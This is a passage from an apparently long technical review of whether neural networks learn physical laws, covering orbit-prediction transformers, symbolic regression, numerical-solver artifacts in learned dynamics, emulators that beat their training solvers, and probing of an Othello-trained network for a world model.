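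They applied this probe to their 109-million-weight orbit network, which they had trained on 20 billion tokens. Its squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast that repeats the last position. For the probe, they made 100 datasets of 100 examples each. The network had to learn a weighted sum of the six numbers in the state (the planet's relative position and velocity and the two masses). After retraining, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

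Vafa and colleagues say that their method is insensitive to equivalent representations, because it depends only on whether two states are equal. This is true of the version with finitely many states but not of the orbit version. The ellipse's dimensions and the planet's angle along it describe the same state as the positions and velocities, but a weighted sum of positions and velocities is a complicated function of them. A network that used the ellipse variables would probably need more than 100 examples to learn such a sum, and could score badly even if it represented the state exactly.

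### Retraining the network on forces

The researchers also retrained the network to predict the force on a planet. In the first experiment, they gave it the true force at 1 per cent of the recorded positions of the eight planets in our solar system and had it predict the rest. Its predictions were poor.

The second experiment used only the strength of the force. The training data came from 9,000 simulated one-planet systems, plus two labelled moments from each of 1,000 test systems. The researchers ran symbolic regression on the network's predictions for 1,000 test points, then repeated this with four more random draws. They called each draw a galaxy. The correct formula is $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them.

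| Sample | Formula fitted to the network's predicted forces |
|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)} + 1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r + m_2}$ |
| Galaxy 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| Galaxy 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| Galaxy 4 | $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$ |
| Galaxy 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

For comparison, the researchers ran symbolic regression on an oracle's predictions and recovered Newton's formula in all five samples. They conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample.

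That conclusion goes too far, because all five samples come from the same test set and the same retrained network, which computes a single function. The variety more likely means that no short formula fits the network's predictions, so the search returns a different poor fit each time. Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. If $m_1$ is the planet's mass in solar masses, the formula for Galaxy 2 gives 0.540 for every planet in the data.

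The oracle's success shows that a learner with the right state variables can succeed on this task without knowing the law. The oracle is a lookup table that predicts a force by averaging the forces at the two labelled states closest to the test state. Symbolic regression finds Newton's law in its predictions because the table's entries are true forces.

### A mass that the orbits do not reveal

The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, which the network may have no way to find. Vafa and colleagues generated each orbit by solving Kepler's equation and omitted the pull of the planets on one another. The planet's mass $m$ then has no effect on its path, because it cancels:

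$$\text{acceleration} = \frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{GMm}{r^2} = \frac{GM}{r^2}$$

According to the paper's appendix, the planets' masses ranged from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-3}$ solar masses. The heaviest and the lightest planet could follow the same path and produce the same tokens, although the force on the heaviest would be 10,000 times the force on the lightest. No one could tell the two apart from those positions alone.

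The network also received the sun's position, and a real sun wobbles as its planets pull on it. But the researchers describe this movement as negligible. Even if the simulation included it, a planet of $10^{-3}$ solar masses at 5 times the Earth's distance would move a sun like ours by 0.005 units, a third of the width of one token's bin.

In principle, the two labelled moments from each test system should be enough to solve this problem. Multiplying one labelled force by the square of the distance at that moment gives a constant, and dividing that constant by the square of any other distance gives the force at that distance. But the network did not receive the labels as input, so they could affect it only by changing its weights. It would have had to store a separate constant for each of about 10,000 systems and recognise each system by its path, and knowing Newton's law would help little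 with either task.

The wide range of the forces was another obstacle. For circular orbits within the stated ranges, the strongest force is about two billion times the weakest. If one planet is a hundredth as heavy as another and ten times as far from its star, a 1 per cent error on the heavier planet's force can be a hundred times the entire force on the lighter one. Retraining minimised the squared error, so it gave almost no weight to errors on the lighter planet.

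The missing mass does not explain every failure. For our solar system, Vafa and colleagues divided each planet's forces by the largest force in its record, which cancels the mass. The Earth's scaled force always points towards the sun, and its length stays between 0.93 and 1. The network had about ten labelled positions per planet and still predicted the scaled forces badly. The missing mass probably doesn't explain the poor result on the probe either, because a mass of at most 0.001 hardly affects a weighted sum that includes distances of up to 42, unless the researchers rescaled the state.

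### Predicting acceleration instead

If the network had to predict acceleration, its input would be enough to determine the answer. Kepler's third law gives a star's mass in solar masses as $a^3/T^2$, where $a$ is the planet's semi-major axis in units of the Earth's distance from the Sun and $T$ is its period in years. A planet with an axis of 4 and a period of 4 years therefore orbits a star of 4 solar masses. Its acceleration at any point on the orbit is then $GM/r^2$, where $M$ is the star's mass and $r$ is the planet's distance from the star.

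Acceleration, by contrast, might be too easy for a network to find. Over short time intervals, a network that can predict the next position could calculate the acceleration by subtraction, using that position and the two before it, without needing the law. This shortcut fails over long intervals, such as the six months used in half of the training sequences, in which the Earth moves to the opposite side of the sun. A better test would use long intervals and leave some stellar masses out of the retraining data, to see whether the network scales the acceleration correctly for those stars.

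### The authors' defence and a reply

Vafa and colleagues anticipated part of the objection about mass. They trained another transformer on 10 million systems of two bodies with comparable masses, between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-2}$ solar masses, and recorded positions relative to the centre of mass. The paths therefore determine both masses. If one body is always three times as far from the centre as the other, it has a third of the other's mass. The orbital period and the separation give the total mass.

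They also made the probe easier by supplying two labelled points from each record and testing the network on the rest of that record. The network still performed poorly, and symbolic regression on the predicted forces gave $m_1e^{-r}$. This is stronger evidence against the network than the five formulas, because the network's input contained everything it needed.

Language models were also tested, with the labels supplied in the prompt so that the models did not have to store them in their weights. OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each received 450 observations from a solar system. The prompt included the force for ten of them, without identifying the numbers as forces. Most predictions for the other observations were poor, although a model that recognised the inverse-square pattern could have calculated the remaining forces. These are 2025 models, and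 newer ones might do better.

The researchers' broader defence is that they make no claim about what such networks could learn. "It's just, have they done it so far?" Vafa told MIT.

In the main published reply, Liu and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the coordinate tokens. The probe's small datasets make this explanation plausible. Each dataset labels only 100 positions, one from each of 100 records, so they cover at most 100 of the 7,000 bins for each coordinate. To extend the labels to positions in other bins, the network has to use what it learned in pretraining about which bins are close together, and Liu and colleagues found that its embeddings gave only a rough map of space. The oracle received plain numbers, which gave it an advantage unrelated to physics.

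Vafa and colleagues could answer that the tokens are part of the network, and a network that cannot transfer because it has a poor map still cannot transfer. That is a fair defence of the result for this network, but a weaker one of the wider conclusion that learning to predict sequences does not lead to Newton's laws, because a different input format might change the result. The re-run with continuous coordinates made the force readable in some networks, but $GM$ was always 1, so no network had to infer a star's mass.

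Retraining can also damage the internal variables it is supposed to reveal. It adjusts all the network's weights to fit a few labels, and may overwrite those variables before the network learns to use them for the new task. *The Observer Effect in World Models: Invasive Adaptation Corrupts Latent Physics* (2026) raises this concern. A probe avoids this risk because it leaves the network's weights unchanged.

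Liu and colleagues' networks could be used to check the transfer test directly. One encodes the force precisely and another encodes the ellipse precisely. If the transfer test detects knowledge of the force, the first network should need fewer labelled forces than the second. If both need the same number, a failed transfer test would be weak evidence that a network does not encode the force.

### Newton's formula from real orbits

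*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) recovered the correct law from astronomical data. It used NASA's records of 31 bodies (the sun, the planets and the larger moons) at 30-minute intervals from 1980 to 2013. One component of the network takes the displacement between two bodies and one adjustable number for each body, and outputs a vector. The network applies this vector to one body and its opposite to the other, following Newton's third law. It then adds the vectors on each body and divides by that body's adjustable number to get the acceleration, following Newton's second law. The vector therefore acts as a force and the adjustable number as a mass, although the training data contained neither.

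The network's predicted accelerations had an average error of about 0.2 per cent, but its simulated orbits drifted off course after several months. The researchers then ran symbolic regression on the component that computes the vectors. After more than a hundred million candidates, the formula with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was

$$\mathbf F = -\frac{G M_1 M_2}{r^3}\,\mathbf r$$

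which is Newton's law. When they put this formula in the network in place of the component and fitted the masses again, the average error in the masses fell from 9.1 to 1.6 per cent. The formula with the new masses predicted orbits as well as Newtonian gravity with the correct masses.

Newton's third law makes the masses recoverable. The Moon accelerates towards the Earth 81 times as strongly as the Earth accelerates towards the Moon, so if the forces are equal and opposite, the Earth must have 81 times the Moon's mass. This works only for bodies that noticeably pull on others. Lemos and colleagues call the other masses "unidentifiable", and their estimates were poor for Mercury and Venus, which have no moons, and for small moons such as Phoebe. In Vafa and colleagues' main simulation, no planet pulls on anything, so every planet's mass is unidentifiable.

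Beisbart objected that the researchers in this experiment had supplied the explanation themselves. They did supply a lot. They assumed Newton's two laws, and that forces act between pairs of bodies and add up. They rotated the data at random during training so that no direction was special, and supplied the logarithm of the distance, which turns any power law into a straight line. They gave the symbolic regression program the distance already calculated and let it use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Lemos and colleagues say the discovery was possible only because of such assumptions.

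The researchers supplied Newton's framework, but their assumptions left open how the force depends on distance, and the same set-up could have produced an inverse-cube law. The exponent, the dependence on the masses, the values of the masses and the gravitational constant all came from the data. The network learned the forces between these bodies over the distances in the record, and symbolic regression turned them into a formula that also applies to other bodies and distances.

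Vafa and colleagues cite this work as a sign that built-in physics is a promising way to improve networks like theirs. But the two experiments differ in more than the built-in physics. Lemos and colleagues' network has a parameter for the mass of each of 31 particular bodies, and for another solar system these would have to be refitted to that system's motion. Vafa and colleagues wanted a network that could handle a new system from its positions alone, which is a harder task.

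### Physics hidden in a score

Lemos and colleagues listed their assumptions, but a researcher can build in physics without noticing. In 2009, Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson reported in *Science* that their symbolic regression program had found energy formulas and other laws in measurements of moving systems, including a double pendulum, "without any prior knowledge about physics". The program searched for a formula $f$ whose value stays constant as the system moves, and scored each candidate.

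Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, showed that for systems with more than two variables, the published score cannot tell one formula from another. For two measured variables $x$ and $y$, it compares the observed ratio of their rates of change, $dx/dy$, with

$$\frac{\dfrac{\partial f}{\partial y} + \dfrac{\partial f}{\partial x}\dfrac{dx}{dy}}{\dfrac{\partial f}{\partial x} + \dfrac{\partial f}{\partial y}\dfrac{dy}{dx}}$$

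The numerator is $dx/dy$ times the denominator, so the fraction equals $dx/dy$ whatever $f$ is, and every formula gets a perfect score.

Hillar and Sommer think that the program actually used a different score, based on ordinary partial derivatives. For a position $x$ with velocity $v$, a formula then does well if

$$v\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} + \frac{dv}{dt}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial v} = 0$$

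The energy satisfies this condition because of Hamilton's equations. If the plus sign is replaced with a minus, the condition amounts to Newton's second law for some systems. Hillar and Sommer conclude that the score incorporates laws of physics, so the claim about prior knowledge appears to be false. They submitted their criticism to *Science*, which rejected it.

Their conclusion is too harsh for a system with a single position, such as a mass on a spring, because there the condition means only that $f$ stays constant. It is fair for systems with several positions, which were their main concern. For a conserved quantity, such expressions must sum to zero over all the positions, but this score requires each expression to be zero. A planet's energy meets that stricter condition, but its angular momentum, which is also conserved, generally fails it on an elliptical orbit. A program with this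 score would tend to find the energy and miss the angular momentum, even though the data support both.

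## Learning the numerical solver instead of the physics

Networks that learn physics usually train on simulated data, which contains the solver's errors. Magyar's leapfrog solver, for example, made a planet's year 1.6 per cent too long, and a network that reproduced its output exactly would make the year too long by the same amount. Testing on held-out data from the same solver would not reveal the error, because that data contains it too.

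A numerical method can affect what a network learns even when the data are exact. Neural ordinary differential equations output a rate of change, which a solver turns into a prediction during training. Other networks output the change from one state to the next, which is usually equivalent to one step of Euler's method, as Farenga and Manzoni (2026) point out in *Learning to evolve by matching velocities*. In both cases, training rewards the network for making the solver's answer accurate, which is different from making the rate accurate.

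### False friction

Consider again the body on the frictionless spring, with position $x$ and velocity $y$:

$$x' = y, \qquad y' = -x$$

Its state moves round a circle in the plane of $x$ and $y$. Suppose a researcher records the exact state $\mathbf s = (x, y)$ every 0.1 time units and fits a matrix $\mathbf A$ through Euler's method:

$$\mathbf s_{n+1} = \mathbf s_n + 0.1\,\mathbf A\,\mathbf s_n$$

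The true next state is the old one rotated by 0.1 radians. Only one matrix makes Euler's method give that rotation exactly:

$$\mathbf A = \frac{1}{0.1}\left[\begin{pmatrix} \cos 0.1 & \sin 0.1 \\ -\sin 0.1 & \cos 0.1 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\right] = \begin{pmatrix} -0.04996 & 0.99833 \\ -0.99833 & -0.04996 \end{pmatrix}$$

The true law has 0 on the diagonal and 1 and −1 off it. Predictions at intervals of 0.1 are nevertheless perfect. From (1, 0), the fitted matrix gives (0.99500, −0.09983), which is the exact position and velocity. Read as a continuous law, however, the matrix describes a different system:

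$$x'' = -0.9992\,x - 0.0999\,x'$$

The last term is friction, which removes about 27 per cent of the amplitude per cycle, so only 4 per cent remains after ten cycles.

Euler's method follows a straight line for the whole interval and so ends up slightly outside the circle. With the correct matrix, this error would make the computed amplitude grow by 37 per cent per cycle. The fitted friction cancels this growth exactly.

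Terakawa, Matsubara and Yaguchi (2021), in *An Error Analysis Framework for Neural Network Modeling of Dynamical Systems*, give the general formula. If the true law is $x' = \lambda x$, training through Euler's method with interval $h$ produces $(e^{h\lambda} - 1)/h$ in place of $\lambda$. They note that this error doesn't matter if the model always runs with the interval it was trained on. It does matter when someone uses the learned law as part of a larger system, or with a solver that chooses its own steps. For example, if a force of strength 0.1 pushes the body in time with its swing, the amplitude should grow without limit, but under the fitted law, solved accurately, it levels off at about 1.

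A researcher can still recover the correct frequency of 1 from the fitted model's step map, which is a rotation of exactly 0.1 radians per 0.1 time units. This requires at least two samples per cycle, because otherwise a fast rotation and a slow one can produce the same samples. The error comes from reading the matrix as the system's rate of change.

### The true law plus powers of the step

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *On Numerical Integration in Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, extend this analysis to nonlinear laws. Suppose the true law is $\mathbf s' = f(\mathbf s)$. They look for a second law, $f_h$, for which the training solver's approximate answer equals the exact answer for the true law. They call it the inverse modified differential equation, and it has the form

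$$f_h = f + h f_1 + h^2 f_2 + \dots$$

The terms $f_1$, $f_2$ and so on depend on the solver and on derivatives of $f$, and one finds them by expanding both answers in powers of $h$ and matching the coefficients. For Euler's method, $f_h$ is the average rate of change over the coming interval:

$$f_h(\mathbf s) = \frac{\text{exact state after } h - \mathbf s}{h} = f(\mathbf s) + \frac h2\, f'(\mathbf s)\,f(\mathbf s) + \dots$$

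Here $f'$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f$. On the spring, $f'f$ is $-\mathbf s$, so the first correction is $-0.05\,\mathbf s$, which accounts for nearly all of the false friction. Similarly, for a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1, with $GM = 1$ and states recorded every 0.2 time units, the learned acceleration is approximately the sun's pull plus a drag of 0.1 times the velocity. Symbolic regression on such a network could return a gravitational force that depends on speed.

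Zhu and colleagues prove that a trained network's distance from the inverse modified equation, cut off after a suitable number of terms, is at most a multiple of the training error plus a term that shrinks extremely fast as $h$ does. Its distance from the true law is at most a multiple of $h^p$ plus the training error, where $p$ is the solver's order, a measure of its accuracy. When they tested this on a pendulum, the error in the learned law grew as $h^{1.01}$ with Euler's method (order 1) and as $h^{1.97}$ with a midpoint method (order 2).

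A solver is symplectic if its steps preserve areas in the space of positions and momenta, as exact frictionless motion does. They also prove that, for a system with Hamilton's form, training through a symplectic solver gives a learned law that also has Hamilton's form and so conserves an energy, though a slightly wrong one. Other solvers do not guarantee this, so a network trained through one may appear not to have learned conservation of energy even if it fitted the data perfectly.

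Lu and Tsai (2025), in *Artifacts of Numerical Integration in Learning Dynamical Systems*, give a condition that shows which way each solver errs. One step of the solver under the learned law must equal one step of the real system. For the spring sampled every 0.1, this gives the following results:

| Solver used in training | Learned growth rate | Change in amplitude per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Euler | −0.04996 | −27% |
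| Implicit Euler, which uses the rate at the end of the step | +0.04996 | +37% |
| Implicit midpoint, which uses the rate halfway between the two states | 0 | None |
| Fourth-order Runge–Kutta (RK4), which combines four estimates of the rate | +0.00000007 | Less than one part in two million |

RK4 looks almost perfect here only because there are about 63 samples per cycle. Terakawa and colleagues trained a network through RK4 on an oscillator with about four samples per cycle, and the learned oscillator's amplitude grew when it should have stayed constant. Their equation implies growth of nearly 30 per cent per cycle. Lu and Tsai also trained a network through RK4, on a damped pendulum. It matched the samples, but in an accurate solution of the learned law the pendulum swung wider and wider. A more accurate solver therefore does not guarantee the right behaviour when the samples are far apart.

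The false terms can also change the apparent physics of a substance carried along by a flow. In one of Lu and Tsai's tests, the substance spread out as it moved, with a diffusion coefficient of 0.01. With an interval of 0.01, fitting through Euler's method gave a coefficient of 0.0299, about three times the true value. Implicit Euler gave −0.0100, which would mean that the substance spontaneously gathers into clumps. Implicit midpoint gave the correct value, 0.0100.

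### Networks that receive two past positions

With a learned acceleration $F$, the simplest Newtonian rule for a network that receives two past positions is

$$x_{n+1} = 2x_n - x_{n-1} + h^2 F$$

Exact positions on the spring satisfy $x_{n+1} + x_{n-1} = 2x_n\cos h$. With $h = 0.1$, the fit gives $F = -0.99917\,x$. There is no friction this time, because the formula treats the past and the future symmetrically, and the spring is only 0.08 per cent too weak. In general,

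$$F = a + \frac{h^2}{12}\,\frac{d^2a}{dt^2} + \dots$$

where $a$ is the true acceleration. The correction is much larger for a planet passing close to its sun. On the most stretched orbit in the data that Liu and colleagues used for their two-position network, the true pull at the closest point is 100, but the value of $F$ that gives the correct next position is about 19. The correction also depends on velocity, while gravity does not. A network could therefore make perfect predictions with an $F$ that disagrees with the inverse-square law, and a researcher who expected $F$ to be the force would wrongly conclude that the network had learned the wrong law.

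In *Inverse modified differential equations for discovery of dynamics* (2020), Zhu and colleagues derived a formula for the corrections in methods that combine several past states. *Error analysis based on inverse modified differential equations for discovery of dynamics* (2022) develops the theory for these methods.

A prediction rule that uses two past states can also contain a second kind of motion that the real system lacks. Lu and Tsai fitted a two-state leapfrog rule to 50 noisy samples of a decaying oscillation. The false component started at about eight millionths of the initial state and grew by 16 per cent per step. By time 10, after 100 steps, it would be more than twenty times as large as the initial state, while the real oscillation would have almost vanished. The good fit to the samples did not reveal this problem.

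### Changing the step and swapping the solver

False terms are easy to detect if one can change the solver's step after training. With the true law, a smaller step should bring the answer closer to the truth. For the spring, an Euler solver gives these amplitudes after one cycle, starting from 1:

| Euler step | True law | Law fitted at a step of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.87 | 1.37 |
| 0.1 | 1.37 | 1.00 |
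| 0.05 | 1.17 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Approaching 0 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

The fitted law is exact at the training step and gets worse at every smaller step. Krishnapriyan, Queiruga and colleagues (2022) based a convergence test on this in *Learning Continuous Models for Continuous Physics*. They measure a trained network's error at a range of steps, some smaller and some larger than the training step. The network passes if its error, as the step approaches zero, is no more than roughly the error at the training step.

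They trained two networks on this same spring with samples every 0.1, one through Euler's method and the other through RK4. The Euler network's error dipped sharply at a step of 0.1 and was much higher at smaller and larger steps. The RK4 network's error fell steadily as the step shrank, then levelled off. The same pattern appeared with a pendulum, a predator–prey model, a pendulum in ordinary coordinates and a swirling fluid. For the fluid, training snapshots were 0.5 time units apart, and only the RK4 network gave accurate flows at steps of 0.25 and 0.8.

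Models other than neural networks can also fail the test. SINDy, the equation-finding method that de Silva and colleagues applied to falling balls, has to estimate rates of change from the data. It failed when Krishnapriyan and colleagues estimated each rate from two successive samples, because this estimate is Euler's formula rearranged. It passed when they used a more accurate estimate from several neighbouring samples.

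Krishnapriyan and colleagues say that a model that passes the test has found some continuous law, but not necessarily the true one. The patched law of gravity, for example, would pass. The test also requires a model whose step size can be changed. A transformer that maps past positions directly to the next one has no such step, so a researcher would have to train it on several time intervals and test it on others.

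Ott, Katiyar and colleagues (2020), in *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?*, had proposed a related test in which the training solver is replaced with a more accurate one. If a network has learned a continuous law, its performance should not drop. They trained networks to classify points and images by letting each input evolve under a learned law. In one task, a particle with friction slid over a landscape with three valleys, and the network had to predict which valley it would end in. The choice of solver made no difference with a training step of 1/256, but with a step of 1/8, accuracy fell sharply under a better solver. Some computed paths also crossed at the larger step, which is impossible for solutions of a single continuous law of this kind.

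Ott and colleagues found a critical step size for each data set, below which swapping solvers did not reduce accuracy. They therefore proposed checking every 50 training steps whether switching to a better solver reduces accuracy, and decreasing the solver's step size if it does.

Their valley task also shows that a successful swap does not prove that a network has learned the true law. The true law has a point of attraction in each valley, where the particle comes to rest. The trained networks had none, and classified accurately with a different continuous law that pushed points from different classes into different regions.

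Similar reasoning applies to networks that imitate Euler's method without containing a solver. In many image classifiers, each layer adds a correction to its input, which resembles an Euler step. In *Continuous-in-Depth Neural Networks* (2020), Queiruga, Erichson and colleagues found that such networks are good discrete models but do not approximate a continuous model. Putting the network inside a higher-order solver helped.

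### Training without a solver

Farenga and Manzoni's method, Velocity Matching, avoids running a solver during training. It joins each pair of successive observations with a straight line and trains the network to output the line's slope at a random point on it. Euler training uses the same slope but always assigns it to the start of the line, where it is wrong in a consistent direction. With random points, the errors at the start and end largely cancel.

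On the spring, the cancellation is almost complete. A matrix fitted this way to samples from the whole cycle has zeros on its diagonal, and its off-diagonal entries are correct to within one part in a million. In general, the error in the training objective shrinks with the square of the interval, whereas in Euler training it shrinks with the interval itself. Across their experiments, Farenga and Manzoni report errors less than a tenth of those from standard training. They could also run the learned laws with other solvers and step sizes without losing accuracy, and the laws conserved quantities that the other methods did not.

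Farenga and Manzoni describe a related method that Hou and colleagues proposed in 2026. It fits a smooth curve through the observations and trains on the curve's velocity at randomly perturbed points. If all one knows is that the law doesn't change with time, Lu and Tsai recommend keeping a solver but using implicit midpoint. This takes more computation, since each step requires solving an equation for the next state.

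Researchers often train networks on long chains of predictions because this makes long forecasts more stable, and that stability is often taken as a sign of success. Farenga and Manzoni also conclude that the stability gained this way is a numerical effect and not evidence of fidelity to the real system. In a simple case, a quantity decays at a rate of 20 while slowly oscillating, and an Euler solver takes steps of 0.2. The correct law makes the solver's answer grow without bound. But as the chain gets longer, the average error tends to zero for every law whose Euler solution decays, whether or not it resembles the correct one.

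### Emulators that beat their own solver

An emulator is a network trained to reproduce a solver's output, so one would expect it to be at most as accurate as that solver. Koehler and Thuerey (2025), in *Neural Emulator Superiority*, found exceptions. They compare an emulator $f$ and its training solver $P$ with a much more accurate solver $\tilde P$, using the ratio

$$\xi^{[t]} = \frac{\mathbb E\left[\zeta\big(f^t(u_0),\, \tilde P^t(u_0)\big)\right]}{\mathbb E\left[\zeta\big(P^t(u_0),\, \tilde P^t(u_0)\big)\right]}$$

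Here $u_0$ is a starting state, $t$ the number of steps, $\zeta$ a measure of error, and $\mathbb E$ an average over starting states. If the ratio is below 1, the emulator is closer to the truth than the solver it learned from.

Their simplest case is advection, in which a flow carries a pattern along without changing its shape. The training solver is an implicit scheme that wrongly flattens waves, short ones most of all. The emulator has two weights and computes each new value from the old value in the same grid cell and the old value in the cell upstream:

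$$u_j^{\text{new}} = \theta_0\,u_j + \theta_1\,u_{j-1}$$

Suppose the flow moves the pattern three cells per step, a setting from the paper, and the training data contain only waves 60 cells long. Matching the solver on those waves requires $\theta_0 = -1.739$ and $\theta_1 = 2.651$. The table gives the factor by which one step multiplies a wave's height. This factor should always be 1.

| Wavelength | Training solver | Emulator |
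|---|---|---|
| 60 cells (training data) | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| 30 cells | 0.810 | 1.017 |
| 15 cells | 0.570 | 1.277 |
| Infinite (a uniform concentration) | 1.000 | 0.913 |

On waves of 30 cells, the emulator's error in height is about a tenth of the solver's, so $\xi^{[1]} \approx 0.09$. It also moves these waves closer to the correct distance than the solver does. But the emulator enlarges them a little every step, and after 40 steps its error in height exceeds the solver's. On waves of 15 cells, it is better than the solver for only two steps. If the concentration is uniform, the emulator loses 9 per cent of the substance per step, while the solver conserves it exactly.

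Koehler and Thuerey proved that the same kind of superiority occurs for diffusion, again on waves shorter than those in training. For the Poisson equation, which describes a steady state, it occurs mostly on longer waves, because the solver that produced the training data was stopped before it converged and its errors are largest there.

They then trained standard networks on advection. On the kinds of starting state used in training, nearly all of the networks were more accurate than their solver after a few steps, though not on the first. On starting states with a wider mix of waves, only a convolutional network was more accurate, and its advantage came from using nearby cells, as the two-weight emulator does. Transformers and other networks that combine information from the whole grid had limited success.

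Koehler and Thuerey trained a network on the Burgers equation, in which a smooth wave steepens into a shock, a sudden jump that travels through the fluid. The solver that produced the training data stopped its calculation of each step too early, so it moved shocks at the wrong speed. The network was trained on only the first two snapshots of each simulation, when the waves were still smooth. When they ran it further, its shocks moved at nearly the speed given by a fully converged solver, and for a number of steps it was more accurate than its training solver. They hypothesize that the network implicitly corrected the unfinished calculation.

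They acknowledge that superiority is not universal. It depends on the equation, the solver, the network, the measure of error and the number of steps, and it is smaller when the training solver is more accurate. They propose searching for starting states that produce it, much as researchers search for images that fool a classifier. Such a search would help explain why superiority occurs, but success on states chosen this way would be weak evidence of superiority on ordinary ones. They also cite a 2024 study by Mohan and colleagues, in which networks trained on flawed simulations learned the flaws.

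### Did the emulator learn the physics?

The two-weight emulator did not learn advection in general, since it fails to conserve a uniform concentration. It did better on shorter waves because its formula flattens them less than the solver's formula does. An explicit upwind scheme, another standard solver for advection, has exactly the same two-term form as the emulator. If the emulator were trained on that scheme's output, it would copy the scheme at every wavelength, errors included, and the ratio would be 1. This supports the explanation and shows that the emulator has no inherent tendency to move towards the true solution.

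Köhler, the first author of the superiority paper, builds his doctoral thesis, *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (2026), around the argument that emulators and solvers are more alike than different. He argues that network architectures mirror the formulas of classical solvers and that the errors of both can be analysed wave by wave. On this view, choosing an architecture partly means choosing a numerical method, and an emulator can beat the solver that generated its training data when its own method suits the problem better.

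The larger networks are harder to judge. Several of them also beat the explicit solver over repeated steps, and the Burgers network produced a moving shock, which was absent from its training data. The second result resembles the generalisation one would expect from a network that had learned the law. But Koehler and Thuerey measured only predictions and did not look for the corrected calculation inside the network. Training it on some solvers that make shocks too slow and others that make them too fast could show whether it generally moves towards the true shock speed.

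Data from a flawed solver also fit more than one law. For long waves, the implicit advection solver gives almost the same output as an exact solution in which the substance also diffuses. If the substance did diffuse at the rate the solver's error imitates, the correct factor for a wave 30 cells long would be about 0.77. The training solver's 0.81 would then be nearly right and the emulator's 1.017 badly wrong, even though the emulator's training data and weights would be the same.

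## What physics testbeds show about language models

Researchers who train emulators know which equation and solver produced their data, but no such equation produced the text that language models train on. People wrote that text about a world they observed, misremembered or made up, and a language model trains mainly by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in it. Researchers disagree about whether this training leads a model to represent the world behind the text or only patterns in the text. Much of the evidence they cite comes from small networks trained on data about games, maps and planets, because researchers know the true state in those cases.

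### What each side counts as evidence

In 2021 Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", a phrase that became associated with the sceptical view. Zidan, Pan and colleagues hold a version of this view in their survey *World Models* (2026). They write that language models lack a grounded understanding of the physical world because they work with text tokens, and that they generally keep no persistent record of the world's state and struggle with causal reasoning and long plans. The evidence for this view is mostly behavioural, such as a sharp drop in performance on unfamiliar tasks.

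The other side relies more on looking inside networks. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls a network trained on the board game Othello a "compelling affirmative example" of an internal model of external states. This side also has behavioural evidence from *From Word to World* (2025), which reports that language models trained to predict the next state of text-based environments tracked that state over long interactions, though only when the training data covered enough situations.

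Some of the disagreement is over what "world model" means. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) explain in *MetaOthello* that people who study the insides of networks now tend to use the term for a representation of the state, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg do. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, it means a model of how the state changes after an action. Zidan and colleagues use this second sense, so a readable state is not enough to count as a world model. Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, opposes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who argued in 2022 that general intelligence requires abandoning next-token prediction. Dubois counts every language model as a limited world model whose state is the text so far and whose only action is to add a token. This is true by definition and leaves open whether the model represents anything the text is about.

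Freeborn distinguishes whether a language model understands language from whether that gives it an understanding of the world. People in the dispute often treat these as one question. The small networks below are relevant mainly to the second, because their "language" is a list of moves in a world with known rules.

### A board inside the network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of opposing discs between the new disc and another of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only the sequence of squares played, each written as one of 60 arbitrary tokens, with no information about the grid, the colours or the rules.

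The network's top prediction for the next Othello move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on the excluded games was 0.02 per cent.

Next they probed the activations for the state of each square. Linear probes did badly, with errors of at least 20 per cent, compared with about 27 per cent on an untrained copy of the network. Probes with a hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7 per cent. The same kind of probe still had an error of about 26 per cent on the untrained copy, so the probe was not computing the board state by itself.

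The researchers also edited the network's internal representation of the board. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output changed for one square, and repeated this in every later layer. The network's predictions shifted towards the moves that were legal on the altered board.

The linear probes had failed because of the choice of variables. In 2023, as Chawla and colleagues recount, Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes work well if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty". The two descriptions are equivalent for anyone who knows whose turn it is, but no linear function converts one into the other. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measures the difference against a floor, which is the accuracy a linear decoder reaches from the list of moves if it ignores every change of colour:

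| Labels | Floor | Probe on the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 0.762 | 0.745 |
| Mine, theirs, empty | 0.803 | 0.986 |

With the first labels, the probe finds only what the list of moves already supplies, but with the second it recovers a board that includes the colour changes. A researcher who looked for position and momentum in a network that stores an oscillator's action and angle would have the same problem.

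Chawla and colleagues report that the finding has held up in other architectures and training set-ups, and *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the probing to several kinds of language model.

### A bag of heuristics

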